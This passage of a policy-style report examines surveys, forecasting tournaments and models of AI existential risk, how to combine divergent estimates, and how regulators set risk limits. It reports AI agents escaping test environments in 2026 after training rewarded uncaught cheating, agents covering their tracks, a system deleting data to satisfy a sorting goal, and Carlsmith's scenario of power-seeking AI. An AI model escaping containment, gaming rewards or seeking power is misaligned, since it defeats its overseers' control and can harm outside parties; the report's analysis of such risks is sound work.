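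The forecasts may also differ from the baseline probability, which assumes no approval regime. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before deaths reached 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. If panelists had already allowed for such measures, their estimates of the danger without those measures would be higher.

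FRI also asked about much smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Fifty deaths is close to the Anthropic draft's threshold for blocking a model, and 62% is not a minute probability. But panelists were most often thinking of cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. A frontier approval regime might do little about an error by an ordinary model that a power company had installed badly.

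The medians hide a good deal of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts across all questions came from experts disagreeing with one another. The other half came from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast.

### Field's survey of why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined which beliefs go with concern or scepticism about existential risk from AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied, about 10%. Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in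 Cambridge.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. On the statement about switching AI off, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93.

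77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can think the risks are exaggerated and still think researchers should work on them.

The least worried respondents also knew least about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field concludes that explaining such concepts better could help. But people who already fear AI are more likely to study the subject, so the pattern does not show that learning about it causes concern. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and Field recruited most of them through the fellowship.

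### The 2023 survey and the XPT

AI Impacts had asked the same main question a year earlier, in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). That October, 2,778 researchers replied, about 15% of those invited, and 1,321 of them answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

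The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers became twice as worried.

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with FRI, describes four stages in which participants forecast and deliberated, with incentives for accuracy. The organisers recruited participants for a long exercise, so the XPT has no response rate comparable to that of an email survey. They defined extinction as an event that leaves 5,000 or fewer people alive, according to the blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level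 Event?* (2023).

The median AI expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Individual answers differed far more than these two medians. Seven participants answered exactly zero, and the middle 90% of the other estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million is near the bottom of the XPT's range. The typical superforecaster's estimate, 0.38%, is 3,800 times as high. Superforecasters also gave extinction from any cause only a 1% chance, so they attributed a large part of that danger to AI.

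The XPT's 3% and the 2023 AI Impacts survey's 5% are similar answers to different questions. The XPT question covered only extinction by 2100. The AI Impacts question also covered disempowerment and had no end date, so a person with consistent views could have answered 3% to the first and 10% to the second.

### How wording moves the answers

In 2023 AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions of its question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for the general version, 5% for a version with a limit of 100 years, and 10% for a version that asked only about catastrophes that follow from humans being unable to control advanced AI. The third median should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction or disempowerment. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome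 easier to imagine.

IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports on an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Depending on the version of the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts also asked how good or bad it would be for humans if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Only 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction.

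About half of the AI researchers who answered the newest survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The share was 51% across all three versions of the question. With 1,489 answers, the margin of sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the true share could be slightly under half even if the 90% who did not reply think like those who did. In 2023, a majority of respondents gave 10% or more only on the loss-of-control version, and that majority was narrow. The words "or more" matter because many people choose exactly 10%. The median answer to the general question was 10%, so no more than half can have given a higher figure.

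In the same survey, question wording affected dates even more. Asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, researchers gave a median year of 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the median was 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year difference. Fears of catastrophe mostly concern highly capable systems, so converting an undated risk into a risk by 2050 requires knowing which of these dates the respondent had in mind.

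In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is consistent with AI Impacts' result, since a person can worry more about other things and still think there is a 10% chance of disaster, but it suggests that few researchers would bring up extinction unprompted. A critic in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to AI Impacts' framing for a related reason. Even in AI Impacts' newest survey, 83% saw the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, as a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

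### How much depends on who answers

Estimates can vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event on AI risk at Harvard, using nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The attendees' mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% in 2023. The attendees had chosen to come, and the organisers had added a condition that development continue "unimpeded". Both may have raised the answers.

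Interviews with insiders also draw on unrepresentative samples. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published videos with 12 current and former employees of the leading AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade recruited participants through its own contacts and that it openly says safety teams are overrepresented.

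Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish daily, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control was before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and still others said nobody knows enough to give an estimate. Most surveys miss the people in this last group, because those who think the question has no answer leave it blank or don't reply.

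The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, after the summer's break-ins. Just over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That is below the 51% in AI Impacts' much larger 2024 survey. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show that concern fell, but the poll gives no sign that the break-ins sharply raised these estimates.

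Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A legislator's aide who consults several chatbots could therefore wrongly infer that human experts have reached a consensus.

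### Why the two camps in the XPT stayed apart

Experts and superforecasters remained far apart after months of discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up study to find out why. It brought together 22 people from the two ends of the debate. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked together for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Neither side moved much towards the other, so a simple failure to hear the opposing arguments does not explain the gap.

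*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that different expectations about questions due to resolve by 2030 explain little of the disagreement between the groups. For the median pair of participants, the two estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. FRI expects the answer to one of the best of these questions to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%. So by 2030 the two groups may have seen the same events and still disagree about the danger nearly as much as they do now.

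The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being or extinction within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Part of the disagreement must be about how soon things could go badly wrong, though the thousand-year question also includes outcomes much milder than an existential catastrophe.

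The definition of the disaster also affected these estimates. When FRI asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median rose from 0.12% to 1%, and the concerned group's from 20% to 32%. For a law meant to prevent mass death, the higher estimates are probably more relevant.

### Combining estimates that differ a thousandfold

A legislator who has an estimate from each camp may want to combine them, but the result depends heavily on the rule she uses. If one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% and another at 0.01%, the plain average is (12% + 0.01%) / 2, or about 6%.

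A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Convert each probability to odds. 12% becomes 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.1364, and 0.01% becomes about 0.0001.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root, because there are two estimates. The square root of 0.1364 × 0.0001 is about 0.0037.
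3. Convert back to a probability: 0.0037 / 1.0037, or about 0.4%.

The plain average is about 16 times as high, and the higher estimate mostly determines it. If the second adviser had said one in a billion, the average would still be 6%. In the geometric mean, a tenfold difference counts equally at any level.

The geometric mean also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both advisers learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so each should multiply their odds by ten. Their estimates become about 58% and 0.1%, which average 29%. But if the legislator averages first and then applies the same evidence to her 6%, she gets 39%. With the geometric mean of the odds, she gets about 3.6% in either order.

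There is also a strong argument for the plain average. Suppose the legislator thinks that one adviser is right about AI and the other is wrong, but she cannot tell which. Then there is a 50% chance that the risk is 12% and a 50% chance that it is 0.01%, so the overall chance is about 6%. If she used 0.4% instead, she would be acting as if she already had good reason to think the adviser who said 12% was mistaken.

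In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates split the path to catastrophe into a series of steps, collected people's estimates for each step, and simulated many combinations of those estimates. Most combinations gave a low risk and a few gave a high one. Bates summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds, which came to 1.6%.

Critics replied that the geometric mean of the odds was the wrong rule. The simulated results represent different ways the world might be, and when we don't know which is true, the chance of catastrophe is their plain average. If there are ten equally likely possibilities, nine with a risk of 0.1% and one with a risk of 50%, the chance of catastrophe is (9 × 0.1% + 50%) / 10, or about 5%. The geometric mean gives 0.2%. An insurer who set premiums by the second figure would pay out about 25 times as often as planned. Bates's result does show that the danger is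 small on most combinations of those estimates, but that doesn't mean the overall probability is small.

The geometric mean also fails when anyone answers zero, because it multiplies the answers together, so any one of the XPT's seven zeros would make the result zero. In the 2023 survey, at least 5% of the answers to the general question were zero, so an analyst would have to replace them with a small number. If exactly 5% were zero, using one in a billion instead of one in a thousand would halve the pooled odds. Most surveys report the median, which avoids this problem but ignores how far the extreme answers lie from the middle.

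The better rule for combining estimates depends on why they differ. When forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, there is a good case for the geometric mean of the odds. The 22 people in FRI's follow-up still disagreed after discussing the same evidence at length. Their disagreement looks more like a choice between rival theories, which the plain average suits better. The plain average of their two medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, compared with 1.7% for the geometric mean of the odds.

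The plain average can give the two camps different weights. A legislator who is 90% sure that the sceptics are right would calculate 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. To get below 0.5%, she would have to give the concerned group less than a 2% chance of being right.

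## Are these estimates reliable enough to legislate on?

Every rule for combining estimates assumes that the estimates contain some information. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the estimates contain far too little to guide a law. They argued this in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't object to academics forecasting extinction, or to companies using the forecasts privately. But a government that restricts what people may do has to explain why, and they think nobody can explain where a figure like 3% or 10% comes from.

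Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ask for evidence behind estimates of AI extinction risk, just as readers would if the two announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. A forecaster could justify an estimate by counting similar past cases, by deriving the probability from a theory that both sides trust, or by asking people to trust her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three approaches fail for AI extinction.

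### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that one could compare a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations in general, with countries leaving treaties, or with forced currency conversions. Extinction caused by AI has even less precedent. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

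Even plentiful data can be a poor guide to extreme events. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a regular statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to 8 billion deaths gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism causes human extinction in the next 50 years. But the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the estimate extends it over a further ten-millionfold range. If the line on the graph bends down slightly, the estimated probability could be 1,000 times lower.

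A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that killed most of humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable model exists for AI, where the unknowns are future inventions and how governments and companies respond to them. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than the asteroid physics, and it doesn't address loss of control.

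That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. In the XPT, the AI expert at the 75th percentile gave extinction by 2100 a 12% chance, while the superforecaster at the 25th percentile gave a figure too small to see on a graph. These estimates differed by at least a factor of a hundred, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as a scenario in which AI accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

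How a question is asked can shift answers by even more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. The lightning example may have lowered the later answers, but asking for a percentage may also have raised the earlier ones. Experts who have thought about the subject for months may give steadier answers than these members of the public. Still, at least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

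Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who can't explain a judgment can't rely instead on her record on other subjects. In their example, someone who is excellent at predicting elections gains no authority about aliens. They also claim that no realistic record could show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

Finally, they suspect that the estimates are biased upwards. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe it too. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction. In AI safety circles, they say, giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment.

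These are plausible reasons for bias, but they don't establish the direction of the overall error. titotal lists some that push the other way, such as normalcy bias (expecting the future to resemble the present) and the wish to avoid frightening information. People who make a living from AI also have a motive to think it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for this less persuasive and leave them out, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict freedom. That may be a good rule for deciding who has to produce evidence, but a legislator can't use it to judge whether 3% is too high or too low.

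One of the biases Narayanan and Kapoor suggest may not be a bias. They expect an unsure forecaster to choose the high end of her range, because common scoring rules penalize her very heavily for giving almost no chance to something that then happens. In another footnote they say more exactly that the rules reward her for reporting the mean of her range, which can be well above the median. But if her range reflects doubt about which of several theories is true, the mean is the right figure to give, as it was for the legislator with two conflicting advisers.

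### What they have changed since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the argument. They repeated it in an April 2025 paper, which Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises as holding that AI risk probabilities lack the foundations that actuarial figures have. *At a glance*, a September 2026 index of their work, still lists the 2024 essay among their "foundational essays".

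In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) now say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. None of the mistakes listed in the essay's summary concerns probability estimates. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about", though he expects AI to transform society over decades.

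### Can a track record expose exaggerated risks?

The claim about track records comes with a thought experiment that readers can check. Forecasters often use the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave 80% to an event that occurred scores ln(0.8), or −0.22. Someone who gave it 1% scores −4.6. Higher scores are better, and over enough questions an accurate forecaster should score higher than a less accurate one.

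Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions, each with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that her average score is higher. Under the Brier score, a common alternative that uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of exaggerating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

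The numbers are this large only if F and G answer different questions. By chance, one will get more near-certainties and the other more toss-ups, which affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their answers and scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, so any difference in their total scores comes from the rare events.

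The following calculation for shared questions is original to this report. Let e be G's floor (here 0.01) and p the true probability of an event.

1. When p is below e and the event happens, F's score minus G's is ln(p/e), which is negative. When the event doesn't happen, F gains about e − p.
2. F's expected gain on such a question is therefore about p × ln(p/e) + (e − p). Averaged over all questions, including those on which the two agree, this comes to e²/4.
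3. The variance of the difference in their scores is also about e²/4 per question.
4. After N questions, F's expected lead is N × e²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × e/2. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations, which gives N = 4 × 1.645²/e², or roughly 11/e².

With a floor of 1%, separating the forecasters takes about 110,000 questions. Only about 1,100 of those have a true probability below 1%, and the rest don't help. The same method gives about 81,000 questions for the Brier score, instead of a trillion. These figures are rough because only five or six of the 1,100 rare events would happen, and the formula works best with larger counts.

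Nobody answers 110,000 questions, but tournament organisers could ask mainly about rare events, and larger exaggerations would take fewer questions to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one forecaster who says 1% and another who says one in a million. Suppose the two gave these estimates on 300 unrelated questions and none of the events happened. That outcome would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) if 1% were right each time, but would be almost certain if one in a million were right. A few hundred questions could therefore provide fairly strong evidence about who exaggerates.

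The comparison with alien landings still holds after this correction. A forecaster might do well on 1,100 questions about bank failures and dam collapses and still know nothing special about superintelligence. Her record would be evidence against upward bias, since it would show that she doesn't generally inflate small risks, but it wouldn't show that her estimate for AI is right. Questions about extinction also can't be added to the record, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

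### Estimating the risk step by step

One response to the missing reference class is to stop looking for a precedent for the whole catastrophe. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, proposes splitting it into parts that do have precedents, estimating each part, and multiplying. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, names three parts:

- **Someone builds AI with greater general abilities than people have.** Forecasters can look at chess, Go and standardised tests, where AI already beats most or all humans.
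- **The AI's aims conflict with ours.** Existing systems have misbehaved in instructive ways. One that was supposed to sort data quickly found that the fastest method was to delete it all.
- **Humanity dies out as a result.** Invasive animals have wiped out native ones, and since humans came to dominate the planet, species have been going extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already considered animal extinctions and thought them uninformative. The precedents show that each part is possible, which is enough to answer anyone who calls the idea absurd, but it's hard to derive a probability from them. The sorting program shows that AI can satisfy an instruction in a disastrous way, but not how often a dangerous system would get through testing. Tokson doesn't put figures on the parts himself. He also relies on a survey finding that most AI experts saw at least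 a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent, which was true for only some versions of the question.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a fuller attempt in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help carry them out, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. He gives each step below a probability, assuming all the earlier ones have happened.

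| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
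| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the risk of AI catastrophe at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He called the numbers unstable and advised readers not to rely on them heavily. When he tried low and high values for each step of the calculation, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

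Small disagreements about each step can multiply into a large disagreement about the total. If a reader accepts Carlsmith's other figures but gives 20%, 40% and 20% to the three steps from the difficulty of building safe systems to humanity's loss of power, her total is 0.8%. A reader who gives those steps 60%, 85% and 65% gets 16%. The totals differ twentyfold, though neither set of answers looks eccentric. This may also be why the survey results vary so widely.

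The method can also mislead in a consistent direction. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, which multiplies out to 1.6%. titotal thinks Silver probably failed to allow for connections between the stages. A candidate who has survived three of them is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chances in the fourth should be higher.

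Carlsmith discusses the risk that splitting a forecast into steps makes the total too low. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the world has probably been bad at controlling them, and a forecaster has to account for that when estimating the next step. He also notes that people rarely like to give any step a probability near 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the total. And a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps, which makes his figure a lower bound if the individual numbers are right. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps and again got about 5%, but he didn't think this proved much because he had worked with the longer version for so long.

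Carlsmith's report also weakens one of Tokson's precedents, humans' control over the fate of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not direct human evolution, whereas developers will control many aspects of how they build AI.

Each of Carlsmith's figures is a guess, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint applies to all of them and to their product. The steps are still useful because they let readers see where someone disagrees and what evidence would change the answer. A legislator who thinks society would respond well to early disasters can lower the figure that depends on that response and recalculate, which she couldn't do with a survey answer of 10% given without reasons.

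### Are rough numbers better than none?

Defenders of forecasting also argue that people need numbers even when the numbers are poor. Critics who refuse to give a number still use words such as "negligible" or "unlikely", which different readers interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people misunderstand numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone about a thousand times less worried. But the 15% figure showed how far her idea of optimism was from theirs, which the label alone would not have done.

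Numerical forecasts also let people follow a changing situation. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24, after some newspapers had continued to predict that it would not. This is evidence for forecasting in geopolitics, where Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that it works, but it is weaker evidence for forecasting on a question that no one can settle for decades.

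A better reason to give numbers is that they can be checked against one another for consistency. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance that AI helps someone shut down the national power grid at 1%. Even if a catastrophe could happen only after such an attack, seeing the attack could raise her estimate to no more than 0.000001/0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If she knows that the attack would in fact raise her estimate to 5%, at least one of her present numbers is wrong. She could miss this inconsistency if she had said only that both events were "very unlikely".

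None of this makes the estimates accurate enough to base a law on. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of it, since they favour forecasting AI milestones and object only to letting extinction estimates guide policy. They particularly object to using the estimates in cost-benefit calculations, where the difference between 0.01% and 1% could determine whether a government stops AI development altogether.

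### Unreliability in both directions

A reader who commented on the 2024 essay asked whether the uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject. If the risk cannot be estimated, nobody can show that restrictions would increase it.

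The reader agreed with their advice to choose policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible, but asked why governments shouldn't also make sure that their policies work if the risk is high. Measures such as fixing vulnerable software might clearly do good if the risk is negligible but not work if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor can still appeal to the burden of proof. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification for it because it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm. That is a reason to prefer freedom when the evidence is weak, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

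Supporters of approval can misuse this point too. titotal imagines a man named Ed who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Ed puts the chance of an enormous Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years at 5%, because he thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one. The best scientific estimate is around 1 in 14,000, so Ed's guess is about 700 times too high. Not knowing the risk from AI doesn't make 5% a safe guess either, but a legislator who leaves the risk out of her calculation is in effect treating it as zero.

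Another commenter raised the more technical problem that AI risk has no natural baseline. We can easily describe the risk from an asteroid if nobody tried to deflect it, but AI companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary business. An estimate of doom is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster states what precautions they expect people to take. The commenter thought this made probabilities useless here, which seems too strong. A forecaster can still estimate a baseline probability by assuming that companies carry on as usual, though most surveys haven't included this question.

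### What the incidents of 2026 add

The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are relevant to some steps in an argument like Carlsmith's, particularly whether developers will run systems they cannot reliably control, but they are not a basis for estimating how often catastrophes will occur.

How much these incidents reveal depends on why they happened. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards deliberately turned off. On this view, the incidents resemble test flights that push a prototype until something breaks, and they tell us little about commercial products. But test flights aren't supposed to damage other people's property, and these agents reached outside companies from inside the tests. The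 incidents are therefore good evidence against assuming that developers contain their most capable systems. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar assumption and now say they were wrong.

The incidents could also make a later catastrophe less likely by warning people. Carlsmith thought there was a 35% chance that unsafe systems would never cause a trillion dollars of damage, partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and prompt a response. Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour became public, and drew a fierce reaction, while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from able to do serious harm.

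Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a less comforting chronology, in which agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, the company disclosed the problem only in late July, and outsiders did not learn how serious it had been until August. A warning that takes months to reach the public is less useful, especially if capabilities are improving quickly. Whether this warning was good enough depends on what companies and governments do next.

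No incident has tested the step from large but recoverable damage to humanity's permanent loss of power. If events had already proved every earlier step in Carlsmith's table, multiplying his last two figures, 40% and 95%, would give a 38% chance of existential catastrophe. Someone could agree with him completely about what happened in 2026 and still get about 1%, by judging the loss of power only 1% likely at that point.

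### Faster progress than experts expected

There is better evidence that experts have underestimated how quickly AI improves. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they did so for cybersecurity. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who expect dangerous superintelligence used to place the worst dangers about a decade away and now speak of the next few years. Four staff members of the research group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR published a report on the company on November 5. They concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work.

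A forecaster who predicted AI test scores badly deserves less trust on future test scores, but her estimate of catastrophe is not necessarily too low, because that risk also depends on how well people can control the systems and recover from failures. If it were certain that companies could build the dangerous systems and had strong reasons to do so, Carlsmith's 2021 estimate would rise from about 5% to about 10%. That increase is serious, but small compared with a hundredfold disagreement between forecasters. Faster progress could matter more if it leaves less time to fix problems between one model and the next, because that would also raise the probabilities of the later steps in Carlsmith's calculation.

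Outsiders can't fully check METR's finding either. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. A sceptic of rapid self-improvement complained that the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed by the trend, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

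## How does ordinary regulation treat small or unmeasured dangers?

Regulators had to act on poor evidence long before anyone worried about AI. Several have published the level of risk they will not accept, which gives some idea of whether a 3% or 0.38% risk is small by the standards of ordinary law. The history of nuclear power, genetically modified organisms and medicines also shows whether governments waited until someone could measure a danger before requiring approval.

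### The limits that regulators publish

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. It normally rules out an "unacceptable" risk whatever the benefits. It seldom asks for more precautions against a "broadly acceptable" risk, which is about as serious as the risks people ignore in daily life. A "tolerable" risk lies in between, and people may run it for its benefits as long as whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

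HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the top of the tolerable region at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers, and the bottom at 1 in a million for both. HSE describes these numbers as guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped gas safety checks, because their tenants faced a much greater risk than the average person.

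HSE advises against most proposals to build houses near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would be above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the usual limit for the public. It is stricter here because refusing a proposed project costs little compared with making an existing neighbourhood safer. An AI approval regime would also refuse systems before anyone used them, but developers would dispute that refusal costs little.

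American nuclear regulators set their risk limits by comparison with other dangers. Under a policy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people near a plant already face. Accidents of all kinds killed roughly 4 or 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the limit comes to about one in 2 million a year. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes a similar 0.1% limit for cancer deaths.

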